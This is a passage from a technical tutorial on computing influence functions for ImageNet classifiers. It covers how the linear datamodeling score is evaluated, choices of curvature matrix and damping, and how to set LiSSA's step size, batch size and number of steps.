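| A, D | 2 | 1.0 | 4 | 3 |
| B, D | 0 | 0.2 | 5 | 5 |
| C, D | −1 | −0.3 | 6 | 6 |

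Four of the ranks are off by one, so the squared differences add up to 4, and the LDS is $1-\frac{6\times4}{6\times(36-1)}\approx0.89$.

Retraining on random halves of ImageNet produces differences that are easier to measure than those from removing one image. If the effects of single images add up, their sums over random halves have a standard deviation $\sqrt{n}/2$ times that of the individual effects. For 1.28 million images, this factor is about 570, which makes the differences large enough to distinguish from the noise that obscures leave-one-out results. However, removing 640,000 images is a much larger change than the derivation of influence functions assumes.

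Park and colleagues train five models on each of 100 random half-size subsets and average the five outputs to reduce the effect of random seeds. Their ImageNet network was a ResNet-18 trained for 15 epochs, so the 500 training runs amount to 3,750 passes over the full dataset. At Feldman and Zhang's rate for ResNet-50, about 4 GPU-hours per pass, this would take 15,000 GPU-hours, and the smaller ResNet-18 needs less. Training ResNet-50 with the 100-epoch recipe would take 100,000 GPU-hours. The models can be reused for any number of queries (Park and colleagues averaged over 2,000) and for any attribution method, including their own TRAK scores, but a new architecture or training recipe needs a new set.

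Some kinds of error do not affect the LDS. Multiplying every score by the same positive number leaves it unchanged, so it can't be used to check whether the predicted changes have the right size. Adding the same number to every score also leaves it unchanged, because all the subsets have the same number of images and every sum shifts equally. A method could therefore label thousands of harmful images as helpful and still get a perfect LDS. An error in the score of the most influential image could also have little effect on the LDS, since one image hardly affects a sum over 640,000.

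Noise also keeps the LDS below 1 even for perfect scores, because averaging over five models does not remove all the differences between seeds. The gap depends on the network, the query and the number of models per subset, so an LDS of 0.3 may be poor in one experiment and close to the best possible in another. Comparisons between methods are meaningful only when the methods are tested on the same models and queries.

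## Choosing the curvature matrix and the damping

The influence formula uses the inverse of the Hessian. For a trained ImageNet network, this inverse either does not exist or magnifies small errors into huge scores, so most implementations invert a different matrix. They must choose which curvature matrix to use and how much damping to add to it. Papers often describe the choice of damping in a single line or not at all.

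### Negative and near-zero eigenvalues

Schioppa et al. (2021), in *Scaling Up Influence Functions*, found negative Hessian eigenvalues in a vision transformer, an image classifier with 300 million parameters. Hoping to better meet the assumptions of influence functions, they started from a checkpoint trained with a method that favors smooth loss surfaces and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10 for 10,000 steps. The model reached a test accuracy of 98.6%, but its parameters ended up at a saddle point, where the loss curves upward in some directions and downward in others. Negative eigenvalues made up 7% of the total mass of the top 100, so they used only the positive ones.

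Damping alone does not reliably fix this. If an eigenvalue is −4.9 and the damping is 5, their sum is 0.1, so the inverse multiplies the component in that direction by 10. Without damping, the factor would be about −0.2. The damping flips the sign, as intended, but also makes the contribution about 50 times as large. To avoid this, λ has to be well above the size of the most negative eigenvalue, and Klochkov and Liu (2024) point out in *Revisiting Inverse Hessian Vector Products for Calculating Influence Functions* that the negative eigenvalues of deep networks are not necessarily small.

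Eigenvalues close to zero cause problems even when they are positive. Schioppa and colleagues show that if an estimate of the Hessian has equal random error in all directions, the variance of the iHVP along an eigenvector grows as $1/\lambda_k^2$, so a direction that is ten times flatter has a hundred times the variance. They also trained an MNIST network with 3,000 parameters, small enough to compute the exact Hessian, and used weight decay to keep the eigenvalues positive. The exact inverse was worse at finding mislabeled images than a version that kept only the largest eigenvalues, as long as that version kept enough of them, which they attribute to the eigenvalues near zero.

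### The Gauss-Newton Hessian

The usual substitute comes from splitting the Hessian into two parts and keeping one. For a single training image, let $h$ be the network's $K$ logits (the raw class scores, 1,000 of them on ImageNet) and $\pi$ the probabilities that the softmax function makes from them. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the parameters, with one row per class, and $e_y$ the vector with a 1 at the correct label $y$ and zeros elsewhere. The loss is $-\log\pi_y$, and its gradient is

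$$\nabla L=J^{\top}(\pi-e_y).$$

Both $J$ and $\pi$ depend on the parameters, so differentiating again gives two terms:

$$\nabla^2L=J^{\top}\big(\mathrm{diag}(\pi)-\pi\pi^{\top}\big)J+\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\pi-e_y)_k\,\nabla^2h_k.$$

The matrix in the middle of the first term is the derivative of the probabilities with respect to the logits. The first term, averaged over the training set, is the Gauss-Newton Hessian $G$. The second term, the residual, contains the second derivatives of the logits with respect to the parameters. Dropping it is equivalent to treating the logits as linear in the parameters.

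To see that $G$ has no negative eigenvalues, move the parameters in any direction $v$. The logits then change at the rates $u=Jv$, and the curvature that one image contributes along $v$ is

$$u^{\top}\big(\mathrm{diag}(\pi)-\pi\pi^{\top}\big)u=\sum_k\pi_ku_k^2-\Big(\sum_k\pi_ku_k\Big)^2.$$

This is the variance of $u_k$ for a class $k$ drawn with probability $\pi_k$, so it is never negative, but it can be zero. Adding the same number to all 1,000 output biases of a ResNet-50 changes no probability, so $G$ has at least one zero eigenvalue and still needs damping before inversion.

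The residual can be larger than $G$. As an example, take a classifier with two classes and two parameters $a$ and $b$, where the difference between the logits is $ab$ and the first class is correct. Along the direction in which $a$ and $b$ grow together, the curvature is:

| $a=b$ | Probability of correct label | Gauss-Newton part | Residual | Full Hessian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.12 | −0.44 | −0.31 |
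| 1 | 0.73 | 0.39 | −0.27 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.14 | −0.02 | 0.12 |

Each logit's curvature enters the residual multiplied by a prediction error, so the residual shrinks as the network fits the data. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) lists two other cases in which all or part of the residual is negligible. In very wide networks, the logits stay almost linear in the parameters throughout training, which makes the whole residual negligible. In ReLU networks, the residual vanishes within each layer but not between layers, so $G$ matches only the diagonal blocks of the Hessian.

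They also measured how much dropping the residual lowers the LDS. They trained small fully connected networks on 1,797 images of digits, each 8 by 8 pixels, and computed the LDS with the exact Hessian, with $G$, and with three cruder approximations. Each setting took about 5,000 retrainings. For a network with eight layers, replacing the Hessian with $G$ accounted for 72% of the total drop in LDS from the exact Hessian to the crudest approximation after 10 epochs, 19% after 100, and 5% after 1,000.

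Hong and colleagues discarded eigenvalues smaller than $10^{-4}$ in absolute value but kept larger negative ones with their signs. The exact Hessian still did about as well as $G$ or better. This suggests that negative curvature carries information about retraining, at least in a tiny network where one can compute every eigenvalue. On ImageNet, the reasons for using $G$ are more practical. Conjugate gradients break down on negative eigenvalues, and LiSSA's iterates grow without limit if damping does not make those eigenvalues positive. An ImageNet network usually still gets many training images wrong at the end of training, so the accuracy lost by dropping the residual may not be negligible.

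### The Fisher information and the empirical Fisher

For softmax cross-entropy, $G$ equals another well-known matrix, the Fisher information. To compute the Fisher information, draw a label $\hat y$ from the network's own predicted probabilities, take the gradient of $\log\pi_{\hat y}$, and average the product of this gradient with its own transpose. The gradient is $J^{\top}(e_{\hat y}-\pi)$, so for one image the average is

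$$J^{\top}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(e_{\hat y}-\pi)(e_{\hat y}-\pi)^{\top}\big]J=J^{\top}\big(\mathrm{diag}(\pi)-\pi\pi^{\top}\big)J.$$

This lets us estimate $G$ from ordinary gradients, without second derivatives. It also means that each eigenvalue of $G$ is the mean square of these gradients' components along its eigenvector, so the directions of high curvature are those in which the gradients are large.

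The empirical Fisher uses the actual training label instead of one sampled from the model's predictions. It takes less compute because scoring the training images requires the same gradients anyway, and Mlodozeniec, Immer and colleagues (2024) note in *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models* that a program could store them once for both purposes. But the empirical Fisher is a different matrix from the true Fisher, and Grosse and colleagues warn that its properties are less favorable.

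Suppose there are two classes and the network gives an image's training label a probability of 0.9. The image's weight in $G$ is $0.9\times0.1=0.09$, and its weight in the empirical Fisher is the squared error, $0.1^2=0.01$. At a probability of 0.99, the weights are 0.0099 and 0.0001 respectively. For a mislabeled image whose given label has a probability of 0.1, they are 0.09 and 0.81. Images that the network fits badly therefore dominate the empirical Fisher, and a value of λ that suits one matrix may be far too large or too small for the other.

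The choice between $G$ and the empirical Fisher especially affects outliers. Every image contributes to the matrix that the formula inverts, which limits how large its self-influence can be. With $G$, the estimated rise in an image's own loss on removal is at most $(1-\pi_y)/\pi_y$, or 99 if the network gives its label a probability of 0.01. With the empirical Fisher, the limit is 1 for every image, however badly the network fits it.

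The empirical Fisher also has far more zero eigenvalues. It is an average of 1.28 million outer products, each of one training example's gradient with itself, so for ResNet-50 at most 1.28 million of its 25.6 million eigenvalues can be positive, and at least 95% are zero. The corresponding eigenvectors have little effect on the scores, because no training gradient has a component along them, but the matrix cannot be inverted without damping.

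The choice may matter less in practice. Mlodozeniec and colleagues compared the two matrices on diffusion models (image generators) trained on small photographs, using a layer-by-layer approximation of each. $G$ gave a higher LDS, but the difference was relatively small. They suspect that the approximation had fixed some of the empirical Fisher's problems.

### Three ways to look at damping

Adding $\lambda$ to every eigenvalue of $G$ makes the smallest eigenvalue at least $\lambda$. The damped matrix is then invertible, and its inverse scales any vector by at most $1/\lambda$.

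Damping is also a filter. If $u_j$ are the eigenvectors of $G$, $\lambda_j$ the eigenvalues and $g$ the query's gradient, then, as Klochkov and Liu write it,

$$\lambda\,(G+\lambda I)^{-1}g=\sum_j\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\lambda_j}\,(u_j^{\top}g)\,u_j.$$

The extra λ on the left changes only the overall scale of the scores. The filter barely changes gradient components along directions with eigenvalues much smaller than λ, halves those with an eigenvalue equal to λ, and nearly removes those with much larger eigenvalues. As λ grows, every weight approaches 1, and the influence estimate approaches a plain dot product of gradients.

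The third view is the one behind the PBRF, where damping is a penalty on moving away from the trained parameters. The damped iHVP is the vector $s$ that minimizes

$$\tfrac12s^{\top}Gs-g^{\top}s+\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|s\|^2.$$

The first term penalizes changes to the network's outputs on the training images, and the last penalizes any movement of the parameters. Along $u_j$ the ratio of the first penalty to the last is $\lambda_j/\lambda$, so where $\lambda_j < \lambda$ it is mainly the damping that limits movement. Damping pulls the parameters toward their trained values, unlike weight decay, which pulls them toward zero. It multiplies the predicted movement along $u_j$ by $\lambda_j/(\lambda_j+\lambda)$, so the size of a heavily damped estimate is not a reliable forecast of the change in loss.

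### The filter on ResNet-50

Klochkov and Liu estimated that $G$ for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet has a mean eigenvalue of $8.17\times10^{-4}$ and a largest eigenvalue of about 470. They used a damping of 5 for demonstration, which reduces the component along the steepest direction to $5/475$, or about 1%, of its original size. The component along a direction with the mean eigenvalue keeps 99.98% of its size.

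The filter changes the gradient much only in a small set of steep directions, so in all the others the estimate is close to a plain gradient dot product. The eigenvalues add up to the trace, which is $25\text{ million}\times8.17\times10^{-4}$, or about 20,400. Because none are negative, at most $20{,}400/5$, or about 4,100, can be larger than 5. By the same argument, at most 1.6% can exceed 0.05, and the gradient's component along every other direction keeps at least 99% of its size.

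That small set may still matter a lot, because gradients are largest in the steep directions. At one extreme, 43 eigenvalues near 470 could make up almost the whole trace. The filter would then remove about 99% of a typical gradient's component in nearly every direction where the gradient isn't negligible. At the other extreme, one eigenvalue could be 470 and the rest close to the mean, and the filter would change the gradient in only one direction. We can't determine which case is closer from the mean and the maximum alone.

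Klochkov and Liu's experiment on a language model with 1.3 billion parameters suggests that a few directions can be enough. By the same calculation, at most about 2,400 of the model's eigenvalues exceed 5, the damping they used. They took ten sentences stating well-known facts and a paraphrase of each, and compared the similarity of their gradients with and without the inverse. The inverse generally lowered the similarity between unrelated sentences, which made the paraphrases stand out. They suggest that the steep directions represent things common to most text, such as sentence structure. Something similar could be true of ImageNet pictures, but an experiment on text can't show that.

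People sometimes choose the plain dot product deliberately. *Under the Influence* (2026) includes it as the simplest of three curvature choices and says there are reasons to think it is better than it looks. Grosse and colleagues found that, on every task they tried, it agreed less well with the PBRF than estimates based on $G$ did. With a large enough λ, however, the dot product would have matched the PBRF too.

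### Rules for setting λ

The simplest way to choose the damping is to copy a small fixed value. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, list defaults of $10^{-5}$ for an explicitly inverted Hessian, $10^{-3}$ for LiSSA, $10^{-2}$ for conjugate gradients and zero for TRAK. Mlodozeniec and colleagues use $10^{-8}$ as a default. Copying a value requires no extra computation on ImageNet, but the value means little without the scale of the curvature matrix. If a program sums the loss over the training set instead of averaging it, every eigenvalue becomes 1.28 million times as large, and a damping of 5 must increase to 6.4 million to have the same effect.

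Setting λ to a fraction of the mean eigenvalue avoids this problem, because the mean scales with the matrix. Grosse and colleagues set λ to 0.1 times the mean eigenvalue of each layer. Estimating the mean takes little compute, even on ImageNet. One multiplies $G$ by random vectors, takes the dot product of each result with its vector, and averages. Klochkov and Liu estimated the mean for ResNet-50 this way, without retraining, with a standard error of about 1%.

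The rule still leaves the factor of 0.1 to judgment. Applied to ResNet-50 as a whole, it gives a λ of $8.2\times10^{-5}$, about 61,000 times smaller than Klochkov and Liu's 5. These are the filter's weights for both values and for one in between:

| Eigenvalue | λ = 5 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 8.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 470 (largest) | 0.011 | 0.00002 | 0.0000002 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.002 | 0.00002 |
| 0.01 | 0.998 | 0.50 | 0.008 |
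| 8.17 × 10⁻⁴ (mean) | 0.9998 | 0.92 | 0.09 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 1.00 | 0.999 | 0.89 |

With λ at 5, the last three rows count almost equally. With the smallest λ, a direction with an eigenvalue of $10^{-5}$ gets about ten times the weight of one with the mean eigenvalue, and the steep directions all but disappear. Both settings are in use, and they amount to quite different methods. (A smaller λ also takes more solver steps, which is one reason to prefer a large one.)

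The most direct way to choose is to try several values and keep the one with the highest LDS. Wang and colleagues did this for several attribution methods on MNIST, two classes of CIFAR-10 and a small language model, using 50 retrained models for each. Raising λ from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-2}$ tripled the LDS of influence functions computed with conjugate gradients. The LDS often rose to a single peak and then fell, and the best settings differed between datasets and models. Wang and colleagues also prove, under some technical assumptions, that a closely related score increases as λ moves up from zero, so some damping improves the predictions as well as making the matrix invertible.

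Training even 50 ResNet-50s on random halves of ImageNet would take about 10,000 GPU-hours at Feldman and Zhang's rate. Once these models are trained, testing another value of λ only requires computing new influence estimates. But the λ that gives the best predictions for removing half the dataset isn't necessarily the best for removing one image.

Wang and colleagues also offer a rule that needs no retraining. For a query gradient $q$ (of the log-odds of the correct label) and the empirical Fisher $F$, compute

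$$t_k=q^{\top}(F+\lambda I)^{-k}Fq\quad\text{for }k=1,2,3,\qquad \xi=\frac{t_2}{\sqrt{t_1t_3}}.$$

Wang and colleagues choose the λ that brings the ratio ξ, averaged over some queries, closest to 0.5. This ratio is close to 1 when the inverse treats all directions alike, as it does under very heavy damping, and lower when a query's score depends on directions that the inverse weights very differently. It comes from an inequality that is sufficient for the LDS to still be rising with λ. Computing the other side of the inequality would require retraining, so they replaced it with 0.5. This worked in their experiments, and thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6 did similarly well.

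They tested the rule in six settings. The largest image model was a ResNet-9 trained on two classes of CIFAR-10. The rule generally did much better than no damping, and in many cases came close to the best λ. Setting λ to the eigenvalue at a fixed percentile did not work consistently for any percentile they tried. For ResNet-50, the rule would take two solves for each combination of query and candidate λ, so 50 queries and ten candidates would need 1,000 solves. That is a lot of computation for one hyperparameter, but it avoids training any networks. Compressing the gradients first, as Wang and colleagues did for their larger models, makes the matrix small enough to diagonalize, and one diagonalization works for every λ.

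Other recent experiments differ on how much tuning is necessary. On diffusion models, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that any sufficiently small λ worked reasonably well with a layer-by-layer approximation of $G$, whereas TRAK, which uses the empirical Fisher and random projections, often failed completely when λ was too small. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) varies λ only from 0.005 to 0.1, on two-layer networks. Hong and colleagues used an eigenvalue cut-off instead of damping because damping would have biased their comparison of matrices, and left a sweep of both settings to future work. None of these sweeps used a network trained on ImageNet, so they can't settle the choice between 5 and $8.2\times10^{-5}$.

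### Signs of a bad choice

If λ is too large, the iHVP points in nearly the same direction as the query's gradient. The cosine of the angle between the two vectors is an easy check. If it is almost 1, the solver adds almost nothing to a plain dot product of the gradients. The ranking may then favor every training image with the query's label, as in Koh and Liang's test without the inverse Hessian.

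If λ is too small, the solver may fail to converge, or the norm of the iHVP may become extremely large. Hong and colleagues recommend recording both problems in any sweep. A ranking that changes with the solver's random seed can also be a sign that λ is too small, since flat directions magnify the noise in each batch.

A modest precaution on ImageNet is to repeat the calculation for a few queries with λ ten times larger and ten times smaller. If the same training images stay at the top, the exact value matters little for explaining those predictions. Feldman and Zhang's influential pairs could provide a further check, which would require one solve per validation image. The weaker pairs would better distinguish a good λ from a bad one, because a plain dot product would probably find the near-duplicates too.

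## Running the stochastic solver: scaling, batch size and number of steps

After choosing $G$ and $\lambda$, one still has to compute the iHVP $s^*=(G+\lambda I)^{-1}g$, where $g$ is the query's gradient. The usual solver is LiSSA (Linear time Stochastic Second-Order Algorithm). Agarwal, Bullins and Hazan developed it in 2016 for training models, and Koh and Liang reused the part that computes an iHVP. Besides $\lambda$, it has three settings: the scaling factor $\eta$, the batch size and the number of steps. With bad settings, it either diverges, which is easy to notice, or returns a vector that looks plausible but is far from $s^*$.

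### From a power series to gradient descent

For any number $a$ between 0 and 2,

$$\frac1a=1+(1-a)+(1-a)^2+(1-a)^3+\dots$$

With $a=0.5$, for example, the sum $1+0.5+0.25+\dots$ approaches 2. The same series gives the inverse of a symmetric matrix if all its eigenvalues lie between 0 and 2. Those of $G+\lambda I$ usually go far higher, so LiSSA multiplies the matrix by a small number η first:

$$(G+\lambda I)^{-1}g=\eta\sum_{j=0}^{\infty}\big(I-\eta(G+\lambda I)\big)^{j}g.$$

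Let $s_t$ be the sum of the first $t$ terms. Multiplying $s_{t-1}$ by the matrix $I-\eta(G+\lambda I)$ moves every term one place along the series, and adding $\eta g$ puts the first term back. Therefore $s_0=0$ and

$$s_t=s_{t-1}-\eta\big[(G+\lambda I)s_{t-1}-g\big].$$

Each step multiplies a vector by $G$, which would require a pass over all of ImageNet. LiSSA replaces $G$ with $\tilde G_t$, the same matrix computed on a small random batch, and draws a new batch at every step. Because the batches are independent, the expected value of $s_t$ equals the value that the full $G$ would give.

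The expression in square brackets is the gradient of $\frac12s^{\top}(G+\lambda I)s-g^{\top}s$, the function that conjugate gradients also minimize. LiSSA is therefore mini-batch gradient descent on a quadratic, with learning rate η. *Statistical and Computational Guarantees for Influence Diagnostics* (2022) proves that the two methods produce identical sequences if they start at the same point and draw the same examples. Like gradient descent, LiSSA diverges if the learning rate is too high, is noisy if the batches are small, and converges slowly in directions with little curvature.

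Koh and Liang used a single training image per step. For logistic regression on MNIST, they averaged ten runs of 5,000 steps each. This took 50,000 Hessian-vector products, fewer than the 55,000 training images, and gave accurate estimates. A single run also found the most influential images, but with more noise. Such small batches and short runs work much less well for deep networks, and Koh and Liang suggest larger batches for non-convex models.

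### Two meanings of "scale"

Published versions of the update differ in a way that causes real mistakes. Zhu and Cangelosi leave the gradient unscaled, as does *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025):

$$r_t=g+\big(I-\eta(G+\lambda I)\big)r_{t-1}.$$

This converges to $s^*/\eta$, so the program must multiply the result by $\eta$ at the end. Wang, Deng and colleagues use the same update but divide the matrix by a "scaling" setting $c$, which equals $1/\eta$, so the result must be divided by $c$. Without this correction, the ranking of training images for one query stays the same, but every score is $c$ times too large.

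Confusing the two conventions is worse. Wang, Deng and colleagues use default values of 5 for the scaling, 1,000 for the number of steps, 50 for the batch size and $10^{-3}$ for λ. A scaling of 5 means $\eta=0.2$. On ResNet-50, where the largest eigenvalue is about 470, each step would multiply the error along the steepest direction by $1-0.2\times470=-93$, and the values would overflow single precision after about 20 steps. ResNet-50 needs a $c$ of about 475, or an η of about 0.002.

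If the code divides only the product with $G$ by $c$ and subtracts the damping term separately, the effective λ is $c$ times the value entered.

### Divergence and slow convergence

Along an eigenvector of $G$ with eigenvalue $\lambda_k$, each step multiplies the remaining error by $1-\eta(\lambda_k+\lambda)$. The error shrinks only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, so $\eta$ must be below $2/(\lambda_{\max}+\lambda)$. The same $\eta$ applies in the flattest directions, where the factor is barely below 1, so the error shrinks slowly.

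Two eigenvalues are enough to show the conflict. Suppose that $G+\lambda I$ has the eigenvalues 100 and 1, and that $g$ has a component of 1 along each eigenvector. The correct answer is then 0.01 along the steep direction and 1 along the flat one. Starting from zero, LiSSA with exact products gives:

| η | Steep, 10 steps | Steep, 100 steps | Flat, 10 steps | Flat, 100 steps | Flat, 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
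| 0.021 | −0.016 | −138 | 0.19 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| Correct | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With $\eta=0.021$, just above the limit of 0.02, the flat component converges but the steep one diverges. With $\eta=0.01$, the steep component reaches its solution in one step, while the flat one takes hundreds. Reducing $\eta$ tenfold for safety makes the flat component converge about ten times more slowly. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tried powers of ten from 1 to $10^{-5}$ and found that the best $\eta$ was 1 on MNIST, 0.1 on FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothes) and 0.01 on CIFAR-10. The LDS was very sensitive to this choice.

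### Klochkov and Liu's rules

Klochkov and Liu showed that two properties of $G$ are enough to choose all three settings: its largest eigenvalue $\lambda_{\max}$ and its trace, the sum of its eigenvalues. Their rules are

$$\eta=\frac{1}{\lambda_{\max}+\lambda},\qquad |B|\ge\frac{C\,\mathrm{Tr}(G)}{\lambda_{\max}},\qquad T\sim\frac{1}{\eta\lambda},$$

where $|B|$ is the number of images in a batch and $T$ the number of steps. The constant $C$ is about 1 if all gradients have similar lengths and larger if a few are much longer than the rest.

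The rules for η and $T$ follow from the error factor. With this η, no direction overshoots, and the error in the flattest directions shrinks by a factor of $1-\eta\lambda$ per step. After $2/(\eta\lambda)$ steps about 14% of it is left, and after $4.6/(\eta\lambda)$ steps about 1%. *IF-CPS* (2026), which applies influence functions to software-controlled machines, turns this into a bound on the error of a single score:

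$$\frac{\|g\|\,\|\nabla L(z)\|}{\lambda}\Big(1-\frac{\lambda}{\lambda_{\max}+\lambda}\Big)^{T}.$$

That bound ignores the randomness of the batches, which is what the rule for $|B|$ is about. The average over many runs can converge while individual runs do not. In the mean squared error, the matrix that acts at each step is

$$\big(I-\eta(G+\lambda I)\big)^2+\eta^2\big(\mathbb{E}[\tilde G_t^2]-G^2\big).$$

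The second term measures how much the curvature varies from batch to batch, and it shrinks in proportion to $1/|B|$. Klochkov and Liu assume that $\mathbb{E}[\tilde G_t^2]-G^2$ is at most $C\,\mathrm{Tr}(G)\,G/|B|$. They derive this bound from a model of how gradients are distributed, and check it roughly on two ResNets and a language model by comparing the traces of the two sides. If the bound holds, the minimum batch size is enough to keep every eigenvalue of the sum at or below $(1-\eta\lambda)^2$.

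A batch of one fails, for example, on a model with 100 parameters where each training image has a curvature of 100 along one parameter and none along the others. If the images are divided equally among the parameters, the average curvature is 1 in every direction, so $\lambda_{\max}=1$ and the trace is 100. With $\lambda=0.1$, the rule gives $\eta=1/1.1\approx0.91$. When LiSSA uses one image per step, the error along a given parameter shrinks by 9% in 99 steps out of 100 and is multiplied by about −90 in the other. These factors average to zero, so the mean over many runs is correct after one step, but the mean squared error grows 82-fold per step. With batches of 10 it grows eightfold, and with batches of 100, the value of $\mathrm{Tr}(G)/\lambda_{\max}$, it shrinks by 18%. Klochkov and Liu construct a two-class problem with the same behavior, so in general the batch rule can't be relaxed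 by more than a constant factor.

Why, then, did single images work for Koh and Liang? Their derivation assumes a stricter scaling, in which η times the curvature of any single image is at most 1. In the example, η would have to be about 0.01, and no step could then enlarge the error, but LiSSA would need about 100 times as many steps. Small batches with a small η and large batches with a large η therefore take similar amounts of computation. Multiplying the minimum batch size by $2/(\eta\lambda)$ steps shows this directly, because $\lambda_{\max}$ cancels:

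$$|B|\times T\approx\frac{2C\,\mathrm{Tr}(G)}{\lambda}\quad\text{when }\lambda\ll\lambda_{\max}.$$

Large batches are still preferable, since a GPU processes the images of a batch in parallel and the steps have to follow one another.

The minimum batch size prevents divergence, but each new batch still adds noise to the estimate, and running longer doesn't remove it. Using a larger batch or averaging several runs reduces this noise. Klochkov and Liu compared these options on a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, using batches of 200, batches of 100 (the recommended minimum), and batches of 10 averaged over ten runs. They tracked how quickly the influences on 500 test images settled over 1,000 steps. The averaged batches of 10 settled more slowly than the other two, even though the ten runs together used as many images as one run with batches of 100.

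### Products and probes

LiSSA needs the product of $G$ with a vector $v$, and for $G$ this takes no second derivatives. For one image, the product is $J^{\top}(\mathrm{diag}(\pi)-\pi\pi^{\top})Jv$, where $J$ contains the derivatives of the logits $h$ and $\pi$ the predicted probabilities. Klochkov and Liu compute it from right to left:

1. Run the network twice, with the parameters shifted slightly by $+\delta v$ and $-\delta v$. The difference between the two sets of logits, divided by $2\delta$, approximates $Jv$.
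2. Run the network at the original parameters to get $\pi$, and multiply $Jv$ by the matrix in the middle. Call the result $w$.
3. Treat $w$ as a constant and backpropagate from the number $w^{\top}h$. Its gradient is $J^{\top}w$, the product.

Each product takes three forward passes and one backward pass. A backward pass takes roughly twice as long as a forward pass, so one product takes about 1.7 times as long as an ordinary gradient.

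The trace of $G$ is $p$ times its mean eigenvalue, and we can estimate it by averaging $v^{\top}Gv$ over random vectors $v$. Computing each $v^{\top}Gv$ requires only $Jv$ and $\pi$, with no backward pass. Klochkov and Liu averaged over 1,600 random vectors.

To estimate the largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\max}$, they use a random matrix $\Phi$ with $d$ rows and $p$ columns to compress $G$ into $\Phi G\Phi^{\top}$, a $d\times d$ matrix small enough to diagonalize. Its top eigenvalue minus $\mathrm{Tr}(G)/d$ is the estimate. Storing $\Phi$ would take as much memory as $d$ copies of the network, so they regenerate it from a random seed whenever they need it. They suggest $d=5{,}000$, with a batch of 5,000 images for each product. The estimate would then take 25 million image products, or about 20 passes over ImageNet, once per network. Power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a random vector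 by $G$ and rescales it, would usually take less computation. Fifty rounds with 5,000 images each take a fifth of a pass.

The estimate of $\lambda_{\max}$ does not have to be exact. The rule sets η to half the value at which the solver diverges, so the solver still converges on average if the estimate is 30% too low, though with less margin for noise between batches.

### ResNet-18 and ResNet-50

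With $\lambda=5$, $C=2$ and $2/(\eta\lambda)$ steps, the rules give the following settings for ImageNet. The trace for ResNet-18 is inferred from the batch size Klochkov and Liu recommend.

| | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 11 million | 25 million |
| Largest eigenvalue | 270 | 470 |
| Trace | about 13,500 | 20,400 |
| η | 0.0036 | 0.0021 |
| Minimum batch size | 100 | 87 |
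| Steps | 110 | 190 |
| Images processed per query | 11,000 | 16,500 |

Klochkov and Liu's table lists a batch size of 5 for ResNet-50. This looks like a mistake, because the statistics they report for the network give 87. ResNet-18 has similar statistics, yet its batch size in the table is 20 times larger.

The Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared eigenvalues) they report for ResNet-50, 26,700, is also doubtful. When no eigenvalue is negative, this norm can't exceed the trace, which is 20,400, and with a largest eigenvalue of 470, it can't exceed 3,100. The figure for ResNet-18, 25,500, has the same problem. If the Frobenius norms were right, the traces would have to be much larger, and so would the minimum batch sizes. The traces are probably more accurate, since LiSSA converged on ResNet-18 with batches of 100. But it would be prudent to estimate the trace and the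 Frobenius norm again for one's own network, and to treat 87 as a starting point.

At $\lambda=5$, LiSSA takes little compute. The solve processes about 1.3% of ImageNet, whereas scoring the training images afterward takes a gradient for every image. In Basu and colleagues' implementation, the iHVP was instead the slowest part, but they timed it on MNIST and CIFAR-10, which are much smaller datasets.

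### How damping drives the cost

The cheapness depends entirely on the large λ. For ResNet-50 with batches of 87, the number of steps grows almost exactly in proportion to $1/\lambda$:

| λ | Steps | Images processed | Passes over ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 190 | 16,500 | 0.013 |
| 0.5 | 1,900 | 160,000 | 0.13 |
| 0.01 | 94,000 | 8.2 million | 6.4 |
| 8.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 11.5 million | 1.0 billion | 780 |

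The last row uses the rule that sets λ to a tenth of the mean eigenvalue. One query would then take about 780 passes over the dataset. With finite differences, that is about 13 times as much computation as training the network for 100 epochs, so retraining without the suspect images would take less. The solver's steps would also have to run one after another.

If λ is a fraction $f$ of the mean eigenvalue $\mathrm{Tr}(G)/p$, the formula for $|B|\times T$ becomes $2Cp/f$. With $C=2$ and $f=0.1$, this is 40 images per parameter for any network, whatever its spectrum, so the size of ResNet-50's eigenvalues does not explain its large $|B|\times T$. Plain LiSSA is therefore infeasible under this rule for any ImageNet network of ordinary size. Preconditioning, which rescales the directions so that they converge at similar speeds, can reduce the number of steps.

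### Stopping early adds damping

What happens if one chooses a small λ and stops after a few hundred steps anyway? Starting from zero, LiSSA with exact products multiplies the component of $g$ along each eigenvector by

$$\frac{1-\big(1-\eta(\lambda_k+\lambda)\big)^{J}}{\lambda_k+\lambda}$$

after $J$ steps. In steep directions the power is close to zero, and the weight is the correct $1/(\lambda_k+\lambda)$. In very flat directions, $\big(1-\eta(\lambda_k+\lambda)\big)^J$ is approximately $1-\eta J(\lambda_k+\lambda)$, so the weight is about $\eta J$, however small $\lambda_k$ and λ are. Damping of $1/(\eta J)$ would have the same effect. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues combine the two cases in one approximation:

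$$s_J\approx\Big(G+\big(\lambda+\tfrac{1}{\eta J}\big)I\Big)^{-1}g.$$

The approximate weights are at most about 23% too low, with the largest gap in the directions that are partly converged.

With $\eta=0.002$ and $J=200$, the implicit damping is $1/(0.002\times200)=2.5$. If the chosen λ is $8.2\times10^{-5}$, the implicit damping is about 30,000 times as large, so the solver in effect uses 2.5 instead of the chosen λ. When λ is 5, the flat directions are already 87% converged after 200 steps. The weight in those directions is what a λ of about 5.8 would give, so the approximation overstates the extra damping in this case.

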